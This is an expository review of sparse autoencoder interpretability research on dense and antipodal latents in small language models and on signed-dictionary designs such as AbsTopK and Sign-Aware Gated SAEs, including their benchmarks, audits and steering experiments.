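To find latents that track position, Sun and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder direction and kept the negative values, because they suspected the whole direction carried the information. They then correlated this projection with the distance from the last period, the last line break and the start of the text. They counted a latent as a position latent if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

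Latents that tracked sentences and paragraphs were common before layer 10, while those that tracked position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Adding line breaks purely as formatting did not change the paragraph latents' behavior, so they seem to follow real paragraph boundaries rather than the line break character. A model must always track its rough position in a sentence, for instance to predict a period, which would explain why the signal is dense.

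Position in a sentence starts at zero and only grows, so it looks more like a common one-sided variable than a signed one. If a pair of latents represents it, one fires early in the sentence and the other fires late.

Another group of latents affects how certain the model's predictions are. The unembedding, the last matrix in a transformer, turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on these scores. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than a small part of their encoder direction in the ten directions with the least effect. Three quarters of these latents were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

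A direction that has little direct effect on the token scores can still change them through normalization. Before the unembedding, the model divides the whole vector by a measure of its size. A large component in such a direction makes the vector bigger, so the division shrinks the other components and moves the token scores closer together. The model then spreads its probability over more tokens, which means the prediction has higher entropy.

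The clearest example is the antipodal pair of latents 13748 and 14325. Their combined activation correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions. Sun and colleagues replaced the residual stream's value along the pair's direction with the SAE decoder bias's value, and entropy fell. The effect was much smaller when they held the normalization factor fixed, as expected if the direction works by changing the size of the residual stream vector. Some other latents in the same group had a negligible effect on entropy, and the team suggests they may carry different internal signals.

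Normalization complicates the idea that this pair is a signed axis. The vector's size depends on the square of each component, so values of +3 and −3 would have the same effect. The sign matters only if the component varies around a nonzero value. Around 10, for example, a shift of +3 would give 13² = 169 and a shift of −3 would give 7² = 49. One latent would then indicate more of the component and its partner less. Some very dense latents do point in nearly the same direction as the decoder bias, which is what such an offset would produce for those latents.

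In layer after layer, one antipodal pair also had a cosine similarity of more than 0.75 with the first principal component, the direction along which the residual stream varies most. The pair remained when Sun and colleagues changed the SAE's size or how many latents could fire, but they could not say what it represents. The other dense latents did not align closely with the first principal component.

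A pair in layer 2 shows how uneven the two sides can be. Latent 15089 fires on words that carry much of a sentence's meaning. Its partner, latent 13092, fires on function words such as "the" and "in", but also on proper nouns. Because names such as "London" are not function words, "content word or function word" would be an inaccurate label for the axis. A researcher who looked only at the first latent could easily mislabel its partner.

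Dense latents do not always have a clear opposite. In the last layer, 21 dense latents promoted or suppressed next tokens that begin with a particular letter. For one of them, 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. These "alphabet latents" had a wide range of antipodality scores, and a property like "begins with R" has no obvious opposite.

### Pairs whose meaning changes between texts

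In the middle layers, some pairs seem to represent a contrast that depends on the text. The latents fire over long runs of tokens, and the active one often changes when the text moves to a new subject. A pair in layer 12 (latents 7541 and 2009) separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Automatic explanations of latent 7541 also depended on the text. Sun and colleagues asked a language model to describe what the latent responds to from five examples at a time. When all five came from one text, the answers were specific, such as a particular series of books or the effects of trauma on children. When the examples came from different texts, the answers were vague, such as lists of related items. The team suggests that these directions may act as registers, which hold whichever idea is currently active and have no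 fixed meaning.

To see whether the directions affect what the model writes, they ran a steering experiment:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the phrases in it that had activated each latent of a pair.
2. The model continued the text once without interference and once with steering toward each latent. To steer, the team removed the residual stream's component along the pair and then added the chosen direction at twice the strength it had reached earlier in that text.
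3. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the phrases for one latent or for the other, or whether the answer was unclear.

The team calculated what share of the judgments changed by steering moved in the intended direction. This share should be about half if steering has no systematic effect. It was 81.5% for a pair in layer 13 (latents 15275 and 11449) and 76.5% for a pair in layer 12 (latents 14906 and 14599).

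The team also repeated the judgments with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For the 11 best-performing pairs, the rate of unclear answers rose from 2.4–5.1% with phrases from the same text to 53–80% with phrases from other texts. For latents 7541 and 2009, it rose from 4.3% to 71.1%.

The steering results show that these directions affect what the model writes. The unclear judgments are weaker evidence that the meaning changes, because a judge may struggle to match a continuation about a casino with phrases about medicine even if both share some abstract property. Sun and colleagues accept that the latents could encode a general property that is hard to describe. Running the same test on ordinary latents with stable meanings would show how much of the increase comes from the change of text alone.

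If the register interpretation is right, a merged value would still show which side of the contrast a passage is on, but not what the contrast is about, and no single pair of labels would work for every text. ON and OFF cells have a milder version of this problem, since their reference changes with the surroundings but the meaning of each sign does not.

### The dispute over dense latents

In 2025, before the full study of pairs appeared, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated dense latents as a problem to remove. They noted that many of them seem impossible to interpret, and traced them to a gap in the training objective. The objective penalized their JumpReLU SAEs for each latent that fired on a token. Averaged over many tokens, this penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, not on how those frequencies are distributed.

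Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents and each fires on 1% of tokens, so an average of ten are active at a time. Another SAE could have ten latents that each fire on 50% of tokens and 990 that each fire on about 0.5%. It would also average about ten active latents, so its penalty would be about the same. If such dense latents reduce the reconstruction error, little in training prevents them.

The DeepMind team changed the penalty, which largely eliminated dense latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. They measured interpretability by having a language model write an explanation of each latent and use it to predict when the latent would fire. They weighted the scores by how often each latent fires, because a latent that fires constantly affects far more tokens than a rare one. On this measure, the new SAEs were as good as the old ones or slightly better.

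A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that dense latents might be the basis directions of real dense subspaces. If so, the new penalty could split the dense latents into rarer ones that are easier to explain but further from what the model represents. The team replied that this was quite plausible, and that they had shared the method as a proof of concept and did not claim it was better than standard training.

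The objection matters for signed quantities. Suppose an antipodal pair of latents covers one axis, and each latent fires on 45% of tokens. A penalty on high frequencies could lead the SAE to replace the pair with several rarer latents for particular ranges or contexts. The pair would then be harder to find, even though the language model hadn't changed. Finding no obvious pairs in an SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model has no signed axes.

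Sun and colleagues argue that their results challenge penalties of this kind. Their retraining test is evidence that dense latents are not only a fault of training. But it cannot show that each dense latent is a useful unit, and the researchers suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. One can accept that the subspace is real and still want a better description of it than these latents provide.

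An informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also found meaning in dense features, but no opposite pairs. The researchers studied a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This relative of the SAE is trained to predict the outputs of a model's MLP blocks instead of reconstructing the residual stream. They looked at the ten features that fired most often and found plausible interpretations for six, many of which concerned punctuation, grammar or how text divides into tokens. They were surprised to find such features, since a transcoder with 30 million features could have split them into much rarer ones.

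Among these features, those with opposite meanings did not have opposite output directions. One fired where a sentence was unlikely to end and another where a sentence or clause could end, but their output directions had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Features for content words, line breaks and commas had similarities of about 0.5. Anthropic explains that two opposite SAE latents can describe the two sides of one line, whereas a transcoder feature describes a change the model makes. Two transcoder features can therefore respond to opposite conditions without making opposite changes.

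In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two sides. They suggest that a model's activations contain a dense part that occupies a few dimensions, matters for the model's computation and is unsuited to sparse features. They think this part is a major source of the dense latents in trained SAEs, and they test the idea by adding a small linear component alongside the SAE to absorb it. A linear component can take both signs, so it would not need to split a signed variable in two. Researchers would then have to work out which directions within the dense part are meaningful.

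### What observation leaves unsettled

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they found. Most of their interpretations come from Gemma 2 2B, with one SAE size and one level of sparsity per layer, and they used GPT-2 only to check the geometry. Both models are very small by the standards of 2026. The proportions of the different kinds of pair could be quite different in a larger model, and the unexplained latents may not resemble the explained ones.

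Comparing the directions of features and latents can give misleading results even when the true features are known. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined SAEs trained on a toy model in which superposition had placed some pairs of known features in opposite directions on the same line. For each pair, the SAE learned a single latent, which fired for one feature and never for the other. A comparison of directions that ignored their sign counted both features as recovered. Across two SAEs, five such pairs accounted for every feature that seemed recovered but had no causal effect through its matched latent.

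Two features in that toy model therefore shared one latent, but in Gemma 2 2B a pair of latents may represent the same variable. Counting the latents on a line is thus no better than measuring the angle between them for telling whether the line represents one variable or two.

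## Experiments with dictionaries whose features can be negative

In classical sparse coding, as Wieciech and colleagues set it out, researchers look for a dictionary of directions D and coefficients z that minimize

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The penalty uses absolute values, so it penalizes −2 and +2 equally, and one direction can represent both signs. Standard SAEs also require coefficients to be non-negative. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the resulting reconstructions as lying in a cone, the set of points that can be reached by adding non-negative multiples of the directions.

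When Sun and colleagues dropped this rule in a control experiment, the antipodal pairs disappeared. Two other teams have focused on signed latents and measured what else changes. Their designs have not become the default. For example, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a later study of SAEs, still defines the coefficients as non-negative.

### Keeping the largest values of either sign

Zhu and colleagues treat an SAE's encoder as one step of an algorithm for finding the coefficients. The step first computes a score u for each latent. It then picks the coefficient z that minimizes ½(z − u)² plus a penalty. With z restricted to zero or above, three penalties give the three common activation functions:

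- A penalty of λz gives z = max(u − λ, 0), which is a shifted ReLU.
- A flat fee of λ for any nonzero z gives JumpReLU. Keeping the score costs λ and dropping it costs ½u², so it pays to keep u once it reaches √(2λ).
- A limit of k nonzero coefficients, with no other penalty, gives TopK.

When coefficients can be negative, the limit of k nonzero coefficients leads to a different rule, which Zhu and colleagues call AbsTopK. It keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. A fixed penalty for each nonzero coefficient would instead give a threshold on both sides of zero, which they left for later work.

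With scores (2.1, −3.4, 0.6, −0.2, 1.5) and k = 2, TopK keeps 2.1 and 1.5, while AbsTopK keeps 2.1 and −3.4. If the five directions are perpendicular unit vectors and their sum, weighted by the scores, equals the input, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped scores, which is 11.96 for TopK and 2.65 for AbsTopK.

This example overstates AbsTopK's advantage, because a trained TopK SAE could learn a sixth latent that points opposite to the second. Its score would be +3.4, TopK would keep it, and the two errors would be equal. In general, an AbsTopK SAE with n latents gives the same reconstructions as a TopK SAE with 2n latents in opposite pairs. When both have n latents, AbsTopK can use twice as many directions. A fair test of whether allowing negative features helps would therefore also include a TopK SAE of twice the width.

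Zhu and colleagues compared TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs with equal numbers of latents, training them on two middle layers of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as the residual stream has entries. For TopK and AbsTopK, k was about a tenth of the number of entries, or 51 active latents in Pythia-70M and 256 in Qwen3-4B. A summary of their conference paper also lists Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B.

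AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. The team also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted text. The score, called loss recovered, is 1 if predictions are as good as with the original activations and 0 if they are no better than with the activations set to zero. AbsTopK generally scored highest on this measure too, although TopK and JumpReLU were competitive in some settings.

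The team then ran six tests from SAEBench, a standard suite for comparing SAEs. Across eight combinations of model and layer, AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven. Many margins were only 0.01 or 0.02, and the scores have no error bars.

AbsTopK scored highest in all eight combinations on spurious correlation removal, averaging 0.25 against 0.21 for JumpReLU and 0.19 for TopK. In this test, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. Researchers then switch off selected latents and measure how much of the possible accuracy gain this achieves. A signed gender latent could have an advantage because switching it off removes both directions. However, Wieciech and colleagues avoided this test, citing a 2026 audit that questioned its reliability.

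### Steering, and the man/woman latent

Zhu and colleagues also steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B toward safer behavior. They measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They compared the SAEs with difference-in-means, which needs labeled examples. This method uses the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. Each cell gives the MMLU score, then the HarmBench score, and higher is better for both.

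| Model and layer | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.0 / 79.1 | 75.2 / 78.2 | 75.9 / 81.3 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.7 / 78.5 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 76.4 / 79.0 | 76.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.8 / 69.5 | 49.1 / 69.8 | 51.3 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.2 / 69.8 | 48.5 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 71.7 | 50.8 / 72.0 |

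AbsTopK beat the other two SAEs on both measures in every row. Difference-in-means was safer than AbsTopK in three of the four rows but never scored higher on MMLU. AbsTopK's HarmBench gains over TopK were modest, at 0.4 to 3.1 points.

These gains more likely come from the AbsTopK SAE learning a better direction than from being able to move both ways along an axis. The test only pushes the model toward safety, which takes one direction. Researchers can also set an ordinary latent to a negative value when they steer, even though its encoder never produces one.

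The most direct example of a signed latent is latent 15741, from Zhu and colleagues' conference slides. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use "man" or "woman", so one pair has "her work" in both versions. The latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in every pair.

This shows that one latent can encode both words, but not that it represents gender. A latent that combined two word detectors in one direction would produce the same result. Testing "king" and "queen", or "uncle" and "aunt", would have been more informative, as would listing everything else that activates the latent.

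### A gate with two thresholds

Wieciech and colleagues built the two-sided threshold and combined it with an existing design, the gated SAE. A gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and penalizes only the first computation, to avoid the shrinkage that the ReLU penalty causes.

In the Sign-Aware Gated SAE, each latent first measures the input along its own decoder direction d, after subtracting the decoder bias:

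t = d · (x − b).

The gate then computes αt + β, where α and β are learned. The latent is positive if the result is above a threshold δ⁺, negative if it is below −δ⁻, and zero in between. An active latent's value is t times a learned gain, adjusted by a learned offset. For example, if α = 1, β = 0, the thresholds and gains are 1, and there is no offset, then t values of 3, 0.5 and −2 give latent values of 3, 0 and −2.

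The original design had separate thresholds and gains for the two signs, but neither turned out to matter. Separate thresholds add nothing to what the gate can already do. For example, thresholds of 1 and 3 are equivalent to two thresholds of 2 with 1 added to β. Separate gains would let the two signs differ in sensitivity, as ON and OFF cells do, but in tests on Pythia-1B, sharing one gain left reconstruction essentially unchanged. Wieciech and colleagues now recommend the symmetric version.

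They also estimated how much smaller a signed dictionary could be. Suppose a non-negative SAE needs H latents, one per feature, and a fraction p of the features come in exactly opposite pairs. A signed SAE needs one latent per pair, so its width is

H(1 − p/2).

If 400 of 1,000 features form 200 pairs of opposites, p is 0.4 and the signed SAE needs 600 + 200 = 800 latents. If every feature had an opposite, the width would halve to 500. The signed design adds three parameters per latent, which is few compared with the 2,048 numbers in each decoder direction, so it saves parameters overall once p exceeds about 0.3%.

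### Half the width, similar reconstruction

The formula gives the number of latents a signed SAE could save, but it doesn't show whether language models contain many opposite pairs. To test the design on real activations, Wieciech and colleagues used Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They took activations from three places near the middle of each model: the output of an MLP block, the output of an attention block (which moves information between tokens) and the residual stream. They trained each SAE three times in each of these six settings, from different random starting points.

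The main comparison is between a signed SAE with 16,384 latents and a non-negative gated SAE with 32,768, and a second comparison uses a gated SAE with 16,384. The table shows the signed SAE's result minus the gated SAE's, at about 64 active latents per token. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reconstructs, and unused latents are those that never fire in the evaluation data. The last column covers only the signed SAE.

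| Setting | R², against double width | Unused latents, against double width | R², against equal width | Unused latents, against equal width | Latents using both signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −73.5 points | +0.017 | −47.6 points | 28.3% |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −34.9 | −0.008 | −26.2 | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54.3 | +0.0001 | −1.9 | 48.1% |
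| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −82.0 | +0.013 | −51.8 | 76.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −62.2 | −0.006 | −56.8 | 32.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −41.3 | −0.002 | +10.2 | 8.2% |

The signed SAE reconstructed MLP outputs clearly better than the double-width gated SAE, attention outputs slightly worse and the residual stream about equally well. At other sparsity levels, its R² stayed within 0.025 of the gated SAE's. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, the signed SAE recovered 75% of the model's loss with about 50 active latents, while the gated SAE needed 59.

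Comparing SAEs of equal width shows that the sign cannot explain the whole fall in unused latents. On Pythia-1B's residual stream, halving the gated SAE's width to 16,384 latents left it with almost as few unused latents as the signed SAE. On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, the smaller gated SAE had fewer unused latents than the signed one.

"Half the width" also overstates how much smaller the signed SAE is in practice. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, about 74% of the wide gated SAE's latents were unused, which left about 8,600 working latents, roughly as many as the smaller gated SAE had. Nearly all of the signed SAE's 16,384 latents worked, almost twice as many as in either gated SAE. Part of its better reconstruction may come from keeping latents in use rather than from letting each one represent two directions.

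### Separating the sign from other changes

Results for variants of the design, all with 32,768 latents on Pythia-1B's MLP output, help to separate these causes.

| SAE | Can latents be negative? | R² | Unused latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | No | 0.711 | 73.7% |
| AbsTopK | Yes | 0.666 | 0.0% |
| AbsTopK selection with gated strengths | Yes | 0.724 | 41.4% |
| Sign-Aware, thresholds starting at 0.001 | Yes | 0.715 | 26.9% |
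| Sign-Aware, thresholds starting at 0.1 | Yes | 0.741 | 0.8% |

The Sign-Aware SAE's advantage over the gated SAE depends heavily on the starting value of its thresholds. Its R² is 0.030 higher when they start at 0.1, but only 0.004 higher when they start at 0.001. Wieciech and colleagues tuned this value for each setting, and the gated SAE has no equivalent hyperparameter. On Pythia-1B, they also held the thresholds fixed for the first 40,000 training steps, whereas the gated SAE's warm-up lasted 2,000 steps. Their variants do not include a one-sided SAE with the same thresholds and schedule, which would isolate the effect of the sign.

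The design also needs an extra reconstruction loss to train the gate when to open, a requirement unrelated to the sign. Without this loss, only about two latents fired per token and 98% were unused.

AbsTopK had the worst reconstruction in the table, although its latents can be negative and all of them were used. Allowing negative values therefore does not guarantee better reconstruction than a good non-negative design. This does not contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU rather than with a gated SAE. The encoders also differed, since AbsTopK learned separate encoder directions while the other SAEs reused their decoder directions.

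### How many latents use both signs

Wieciech and colleagues counted a latent as using both signs if it fired at least 32 times in each direction on held-out text. Across both widths, the share of such latents ranged from 3.9% on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream to 76.7% on its MLP output. It was generally low for attention outputs. Also requiring the two sides to be roughly balanced lowered the share from 76.7% to 38.7% on SmolLM3-3B's MLP output and from 28.3% to 9.0% on Pythia-1B's.

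The pattern changed when the analysis included only the 64 latents with the strongest activations in each setting and compared their peak values on the two sides. On Pythia-1B's attention output, 12 of the 64 were two-sided, but at most one was on either model's MLP output. Most of the two-sided latents in the MLP settings therefore lie outside this group.

The shares are too low for sign sharing to explain why half the width was enough. If a share q of signed latents each replace two ordinary ones, a non-negative SAE needs 1 + q times as many latents. On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, q is 8.2% for the half-width SAE, so its 16,384 signed latents are equivalent to about 17,700 ordinary ones. Yet its R² was within 0.001 of that of a gated SAE with 32,768 latents, so the wider SAE's extra latents must have contributed very little.

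The share of latents that use both signs depends on the SAE as well as the language model. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, essentially all of AbsTopK's latents used both signs, compared with about 30% in the Sign-Aware SAEs. The activations were the same, so the difference comes from the SAEs. AbsTopK has no threshold to keep weak activations on one side at zero, and it selects latents only by absolute size. Wieciech and colleagues therefore treat the share as a measure of how the dictionary uses its capacity, not as an estimate of how many opposite features the model has.

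### Tests with known signed variables

In synthetic data, researchers know which variables have a sign. For one test, Wieciech and colleagues generated data in 512 dimensions from 128 signed axes. Each axis was active 5% of the time, and its positive and negative values had different distributions. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error at one setting of the sparsity penalty.

| Design | Non-negative, 128 latents | Non-negative, 256 latents | Signed, 128 latents |
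|---|---|---|---|
| Without a gate | 0.0180 | 0.0173 | 0.0111 |
| With a gate | 0.0130 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Allowing negative values reduced the error with and without a gate, although the ungated SAEs differed somewhat in how many latents were active. With a gate, 128 signed latents matched 256 non-negative ones, as the width formula predicts when every feature has an opposite. Without a gate, the signed SAE underestimated values so much that they needed scaling up by about 25%, compared with about 5% for the gated version.

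A second experiment used 1,024 simulated sensors to test whether an SAE could detect readings that were too high or too low. The signed SAE detected more than 99% of the deviations in both directions, with false alarms on 1% of normal data. But the team had taken the directions of these deviations from a signed SAE trained on the same data. When they used random directions instead, the detection rate fell to the false-alarm rate. The experiment shows that a signed latent can flag deviations in either direction along an axis it already represents, but not that a signed SAE will learn the axes an engineer cares about.

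In the third and most difficult test, the team placed opposite pairs of features in a two-dimensional plane and checked whether one signed latent would represent each pair. One did when only a single pair was active at a time. With 16 pairs and two or more active together, fewer than 5% of pairs had one latent that aligned with the axis and had the correct sign on both sides. Some information about the sign survived, as the correlation between the best latent and the true value was about 0.55.

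Wieciech and colleagues therefore do not claim that a signed SAE will recover one latent per pair under the crowding found in real models. But the test may be too hard. With 16 axes in a plane, many combinations of two axes produce nearly the same point. In the 512-dimensional data, the signed SAE recovered the axes even though an average of 6.4 were active at once. Failure seems to depend on both how crowded the space is and how many pairs are active. It is unknown where a language model falls between these two cases.

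### A collapse at full width

Signed SAEs with 32,768 latents trained well in five of the six settings, but their reconstruction collapsed on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream. R² was about zero with 64 active latents and fell to −4.3 at one other sparsity level. A negative R² means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation. The half-width SAE's R² never fell below 0.985 in the same setting.

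The SAE with 32,768 signed latents collapsed because its training was unstable, so the collapse is not evidence about how many signed features the model has. Training periodically reinitializes latents that have stopped firing, but of the two SAEs, only the half-width one also had those latents' thresholds reset. Wieciech and colleagues examined all their saved runs and found that reconstruction usually broke down within a few steps of the thresholds starting to learn. Half-width SAEs without the resets also collapsed in many runs. No run with the resets collapsed at either width, although a few full-width runs became somewhat worse.

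### Economy and use

A signed SAE can describe a model's activations with fewer latents, but this does not show that the model uses signed variables. A TopK SAE with mirrored pairs can match any AbsTopK SAE exactly, so no reconstruction score can be evidence for one signed variable over two features that point in opposite directions.

A signed latent can also save space by combining unrelated features. Wieciech and colleagues calculated the cost for two equally important features that are never active together. If the cosine similarity between their directions is c, where c is zero or negative, representing both with one signed latent loses a fraction

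(1 + c)/2

of their combined squared size. Perpendicular features lose half, features with c = −0.5 lose a quarter, and exactly opposite features lose nothing. If a model stored chess and rainfall in opposite directions, combining them would therefore save as much as combining pressure too high and pressure too low.

A network can also use the two sides of a shared direction differently, as in image networks with CReLU, where the weights for the two sides were loosely related. Testing this in language models requires examining what activates each side of a latent and how each side changes the model's output. Wieciech and colleagues examined these separately, using a blinded audit and direct interventions.

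## Tests of whether the two sides of a pair mean opposite things

Two latents that are halves of one signed variable should never fire on the same token. Passing this test doesn't show that they mean opposite things, because latents with exactly opposite encoder directions can pass it whatever they represent, as the dense pairs in Gemma 2 showed. With ReLU, such latents can never fire together if their biases sum to zero or less.

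Only one latent of an opposite pair may fire even when both concepts are present. Suppose a model stores chess along one direction and rainfall along the opposite one, and a text contains chess at strength 3 and rainfall at strength 2. The residual stream's component along the chess direction is then 3 − 2 = 1, so if the biases are zero, only the chess latent fires. Someone who counted activations could wrongly conclude that chess and rainfall never occur together.

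Two latents with nearly opposite encoder directions can fire together, but only rarely. With zero biases and inputs spread evenly in every direction, two latents with an encoder cosine of −0.95 would both fire on about 5% of inputs, compared with 25% for perpendicular latents.

### What activates each side

Wieciech and colleagues ran a blinded audit of the texts. They randomly selected 150 two-signed latents from their half-width Sign-Aware SAEs, 25 from each of the six settings, and fixed the selection before looking at any text. For each side of a latent they collected 12 excerpts: the 8 with the strongest activations and 4 random ones that also activated it. The excerpts highlighted the activating token but did not show the activation's sign or strength.

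Two frontier language models acted as judges, each with its own random ordering of the items and sides. Each judge first described the two sides, then classified them as opposites, in the same domain but not opposites, unrelated, or unclear.

The judges also saw control items, without knowing which items were controls. The most important controls were random pairings, which combined sides from different latents. The table gives the share of each group that the judges considered unrelated.

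| Items | Number | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-Aware latents | 150 | 64% |
| AbsTopK latents | 30 | 59% |
| Nearly opposite pairs of latents in a gated SAE | 30 | 63% |
| Random pairings | 30 | 65% |

Only 2 of the 135 Sign-Aware latents with a consensus label (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%) had sides with opposite meanings, and none of the random pairings did. Wieciech and colleagues had predicted in advance that their latents would do better than random pairings, but the data did not support this. Opposite meanings that could be named were also rare among the AbsTopK latents and the gated pairs. One exception was a latent in Pythia-1B's residual stream, which both judges independently described as separating concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

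The judges were competent but not very sensitive. Both recognized all four clear opposites that the team had included as a check. In another 12 items, both sets of excerpts came from the same side of one latent, so a perfect judge would have found them related every time. The judges did so 75% of the time. Their agreement with each other was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

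A more serious limitation is that both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents, about 54 of the 150. A judge cannot tell that two sides are opposites if it cannot describe them. But even if both of the opposites found were among those 54, the rate would be only about 4%, so unreadable latents alone do not explain why so few were found.

The audit could also miss the context-dependent pairs that Sun and colleagues found, whose meaning seems to change from text to text. Such a pair would look incoherent across 12 excerpts from different texts, even if its two sides contrasted clearly within each text. The sample of gated pairs is also small, and the team chose them for their opposite directions rather than for how often they fired. If 5% of such pairs had opposite meanings, a sample of 30 would contain none about a fifth of the time. The audit is therefore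 good evidence against assuming that a typical pair has opposite meanings, but weaker evidence about dense pairs.

Blinding matters because chosen examples can make almost any two sides look like a contrast. Wieciech and colleagues also describe a latent in Pythia-1B's attention output whose positive side fires on text about Parent Revolution, an education-reform group, and whose negative side fires on text about media companies that Rupert Murdoch owns. A reader could easily invent a political axis to connect these topics. An AI assistant wrote the descriptions from the strongest examples, and the team warns readers not to treat them as evidence of opposite meanings.

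### What each side does to the output

The same latents looked much more like signed axes when Wieciech and colleagues changed them and watched the model's output. Their edit moves a latent from its current value a to a chosen value a\* and leaves everything else in the activation vector x alone:

x′ = x + (a\* − a)d,

where d is the latent's decoder direction. They tried seven values from each latent's own range, from strongly negative to strongly positive, on 12 texts that activated it. For the two extreme values, they recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. The sign-consistency score is

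score = −corr(Δ₊, Δ₋),

where Δ₊ is the list of changes at the positive extreme and Δ₋ is the list at the negative one. A score of 1 means that the tokens one edit makes more likely are the ones the other makes less likely, in proportion. A score of −1 means that both edits change the output in the same way.

| What the edits changed | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware latents, Pythia-1B (MLP, attention, residual stream) | 0.97, 0.92, 0.96 |
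| Sign-Aware latents, SmolLM3-3B (MLP, attention, residual stream) | 0.80, 0.52, 0.80 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, with edits of the same size | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Nearly opposite pairs in a gated SAE | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The effect of a Sign-Aware latent also changed steadily with its value, and the edits did little damage to the model's predictions elsewhere. Moving either way along a random direction mainly made the output worse, in similar ways. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that adjusting one signed latent controls its effect in both directions, while adjusting a pair of opposite non-negative latents does not.

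The first half of that conclusion is well supported, although the latents in SmolLM3-3B's attention output were clearly weaker. The second half needs more care. If the decoder directions of a pair were exact opposites, raising the first latent by 2 would add 2d to the activations and raising the second by 2 would add −2d. A single signed latent with direction d would make the same edits and get the same score, so splitting an axis between two latents cannot turn a positive score into a negative one.

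The negative scores must have another cause. One possible cause is that the gated pairs were only nearly opposite. The edits may also have differed in size, or the lines these pairs lie on may, like random directions, have little specific effect on the output. The 30 gated pairs did not behave like axes under these edits, but a pair closer to exactly opposite might.

The score compares effects on tokens, so a latent can work in both directions without its two sides having opposite meanings. Suppose that moving along d makes chess words more likely and weather words less likely, and moving the other way reverses both changes. The score is then close to 1, but chess is not the opposite of weather. Some reversal is built in because token probabilities sum to 1, so making some tokens more likely makes others less likely. The model's response to a small enough edit is also nearly linear, so reversing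 the edit reverses the effect. Random directions probably scored below zero because edits in either direction caused general disruption that outweighed their specific effects.

A high score does not require the negative side to have a meaning of its own. In a text about chess, raising a chess latent makes chess words more likely, and lowering it removes the chess signal already there. These changes are opposite, even though lowering the latent does not add a signal for something else.

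Wieciech and colleagues attribute the gap between the audit and the interventions to the SAE's training objective, which favors pairing features that rarely occur together, whether or not a person would call them opposites. In SmolLM3-3B, for example, one latent's positive side fires at the ends of clauses in expository or narrative prose, and its negative side fires in the middle of dialogue. These contexts exclude each other but are not opposites. Color-opponent cells raised a similar problem, since "blue" and "yellow" turned out to be poor names for the ends of a real axis.

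### Whether opposite meanings point in opposite directions

The audit looked for opposite meanings on the two sides of a line. An informal study posted on a forum in 2025 instead started with 20 pairs of opposites, such as happy and sad, and measured the angle between the latents that matched each pair. The researchers found these latents by searching the automatic explanations for Gemma Scope's SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, at layers 10 and 20. When several latents matched a word, the researchers compared every combination.

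The average cosine similarity between opposites was close to that of 20 random pairs, for both encoder and decoder directions. A few pairs stood out, but with no consistent pattern. As a check, the researchers compared each latent's encoder direction with its decoder direction. Those similarities averaged 0.72 to 0.76, so the measurement could detect related directions.

They then searched all the decoder directions for the most nearly opposite pairs. The closest pair at layer 10 had a cosine of −0.99. One direction was explained as "Great" in phrases or titles, and the other as questions about measurements. Other pairs matched sports injuries with celestial bodies (−0.96) and cooking with baseball games (−0.92). The pairs at layer 20 were no easier to relate in meaning, such as the beginning of a document and verbs from medical or technical texts (−0.99).

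These explanations are weak evidence because a language model wrote them from a limited set of examples. Nearly opposite latents are often dense, and Sun and colleagues found that automatic explanations of one dense latent changed with the texts used. Some of the odd combinations may therefore be poor descriptions of a real contrast. But the blinded audit, which used excerpts instead of existing explanations, also found few opposites, so poor explanations are unlikely to be the only reason so few were found.

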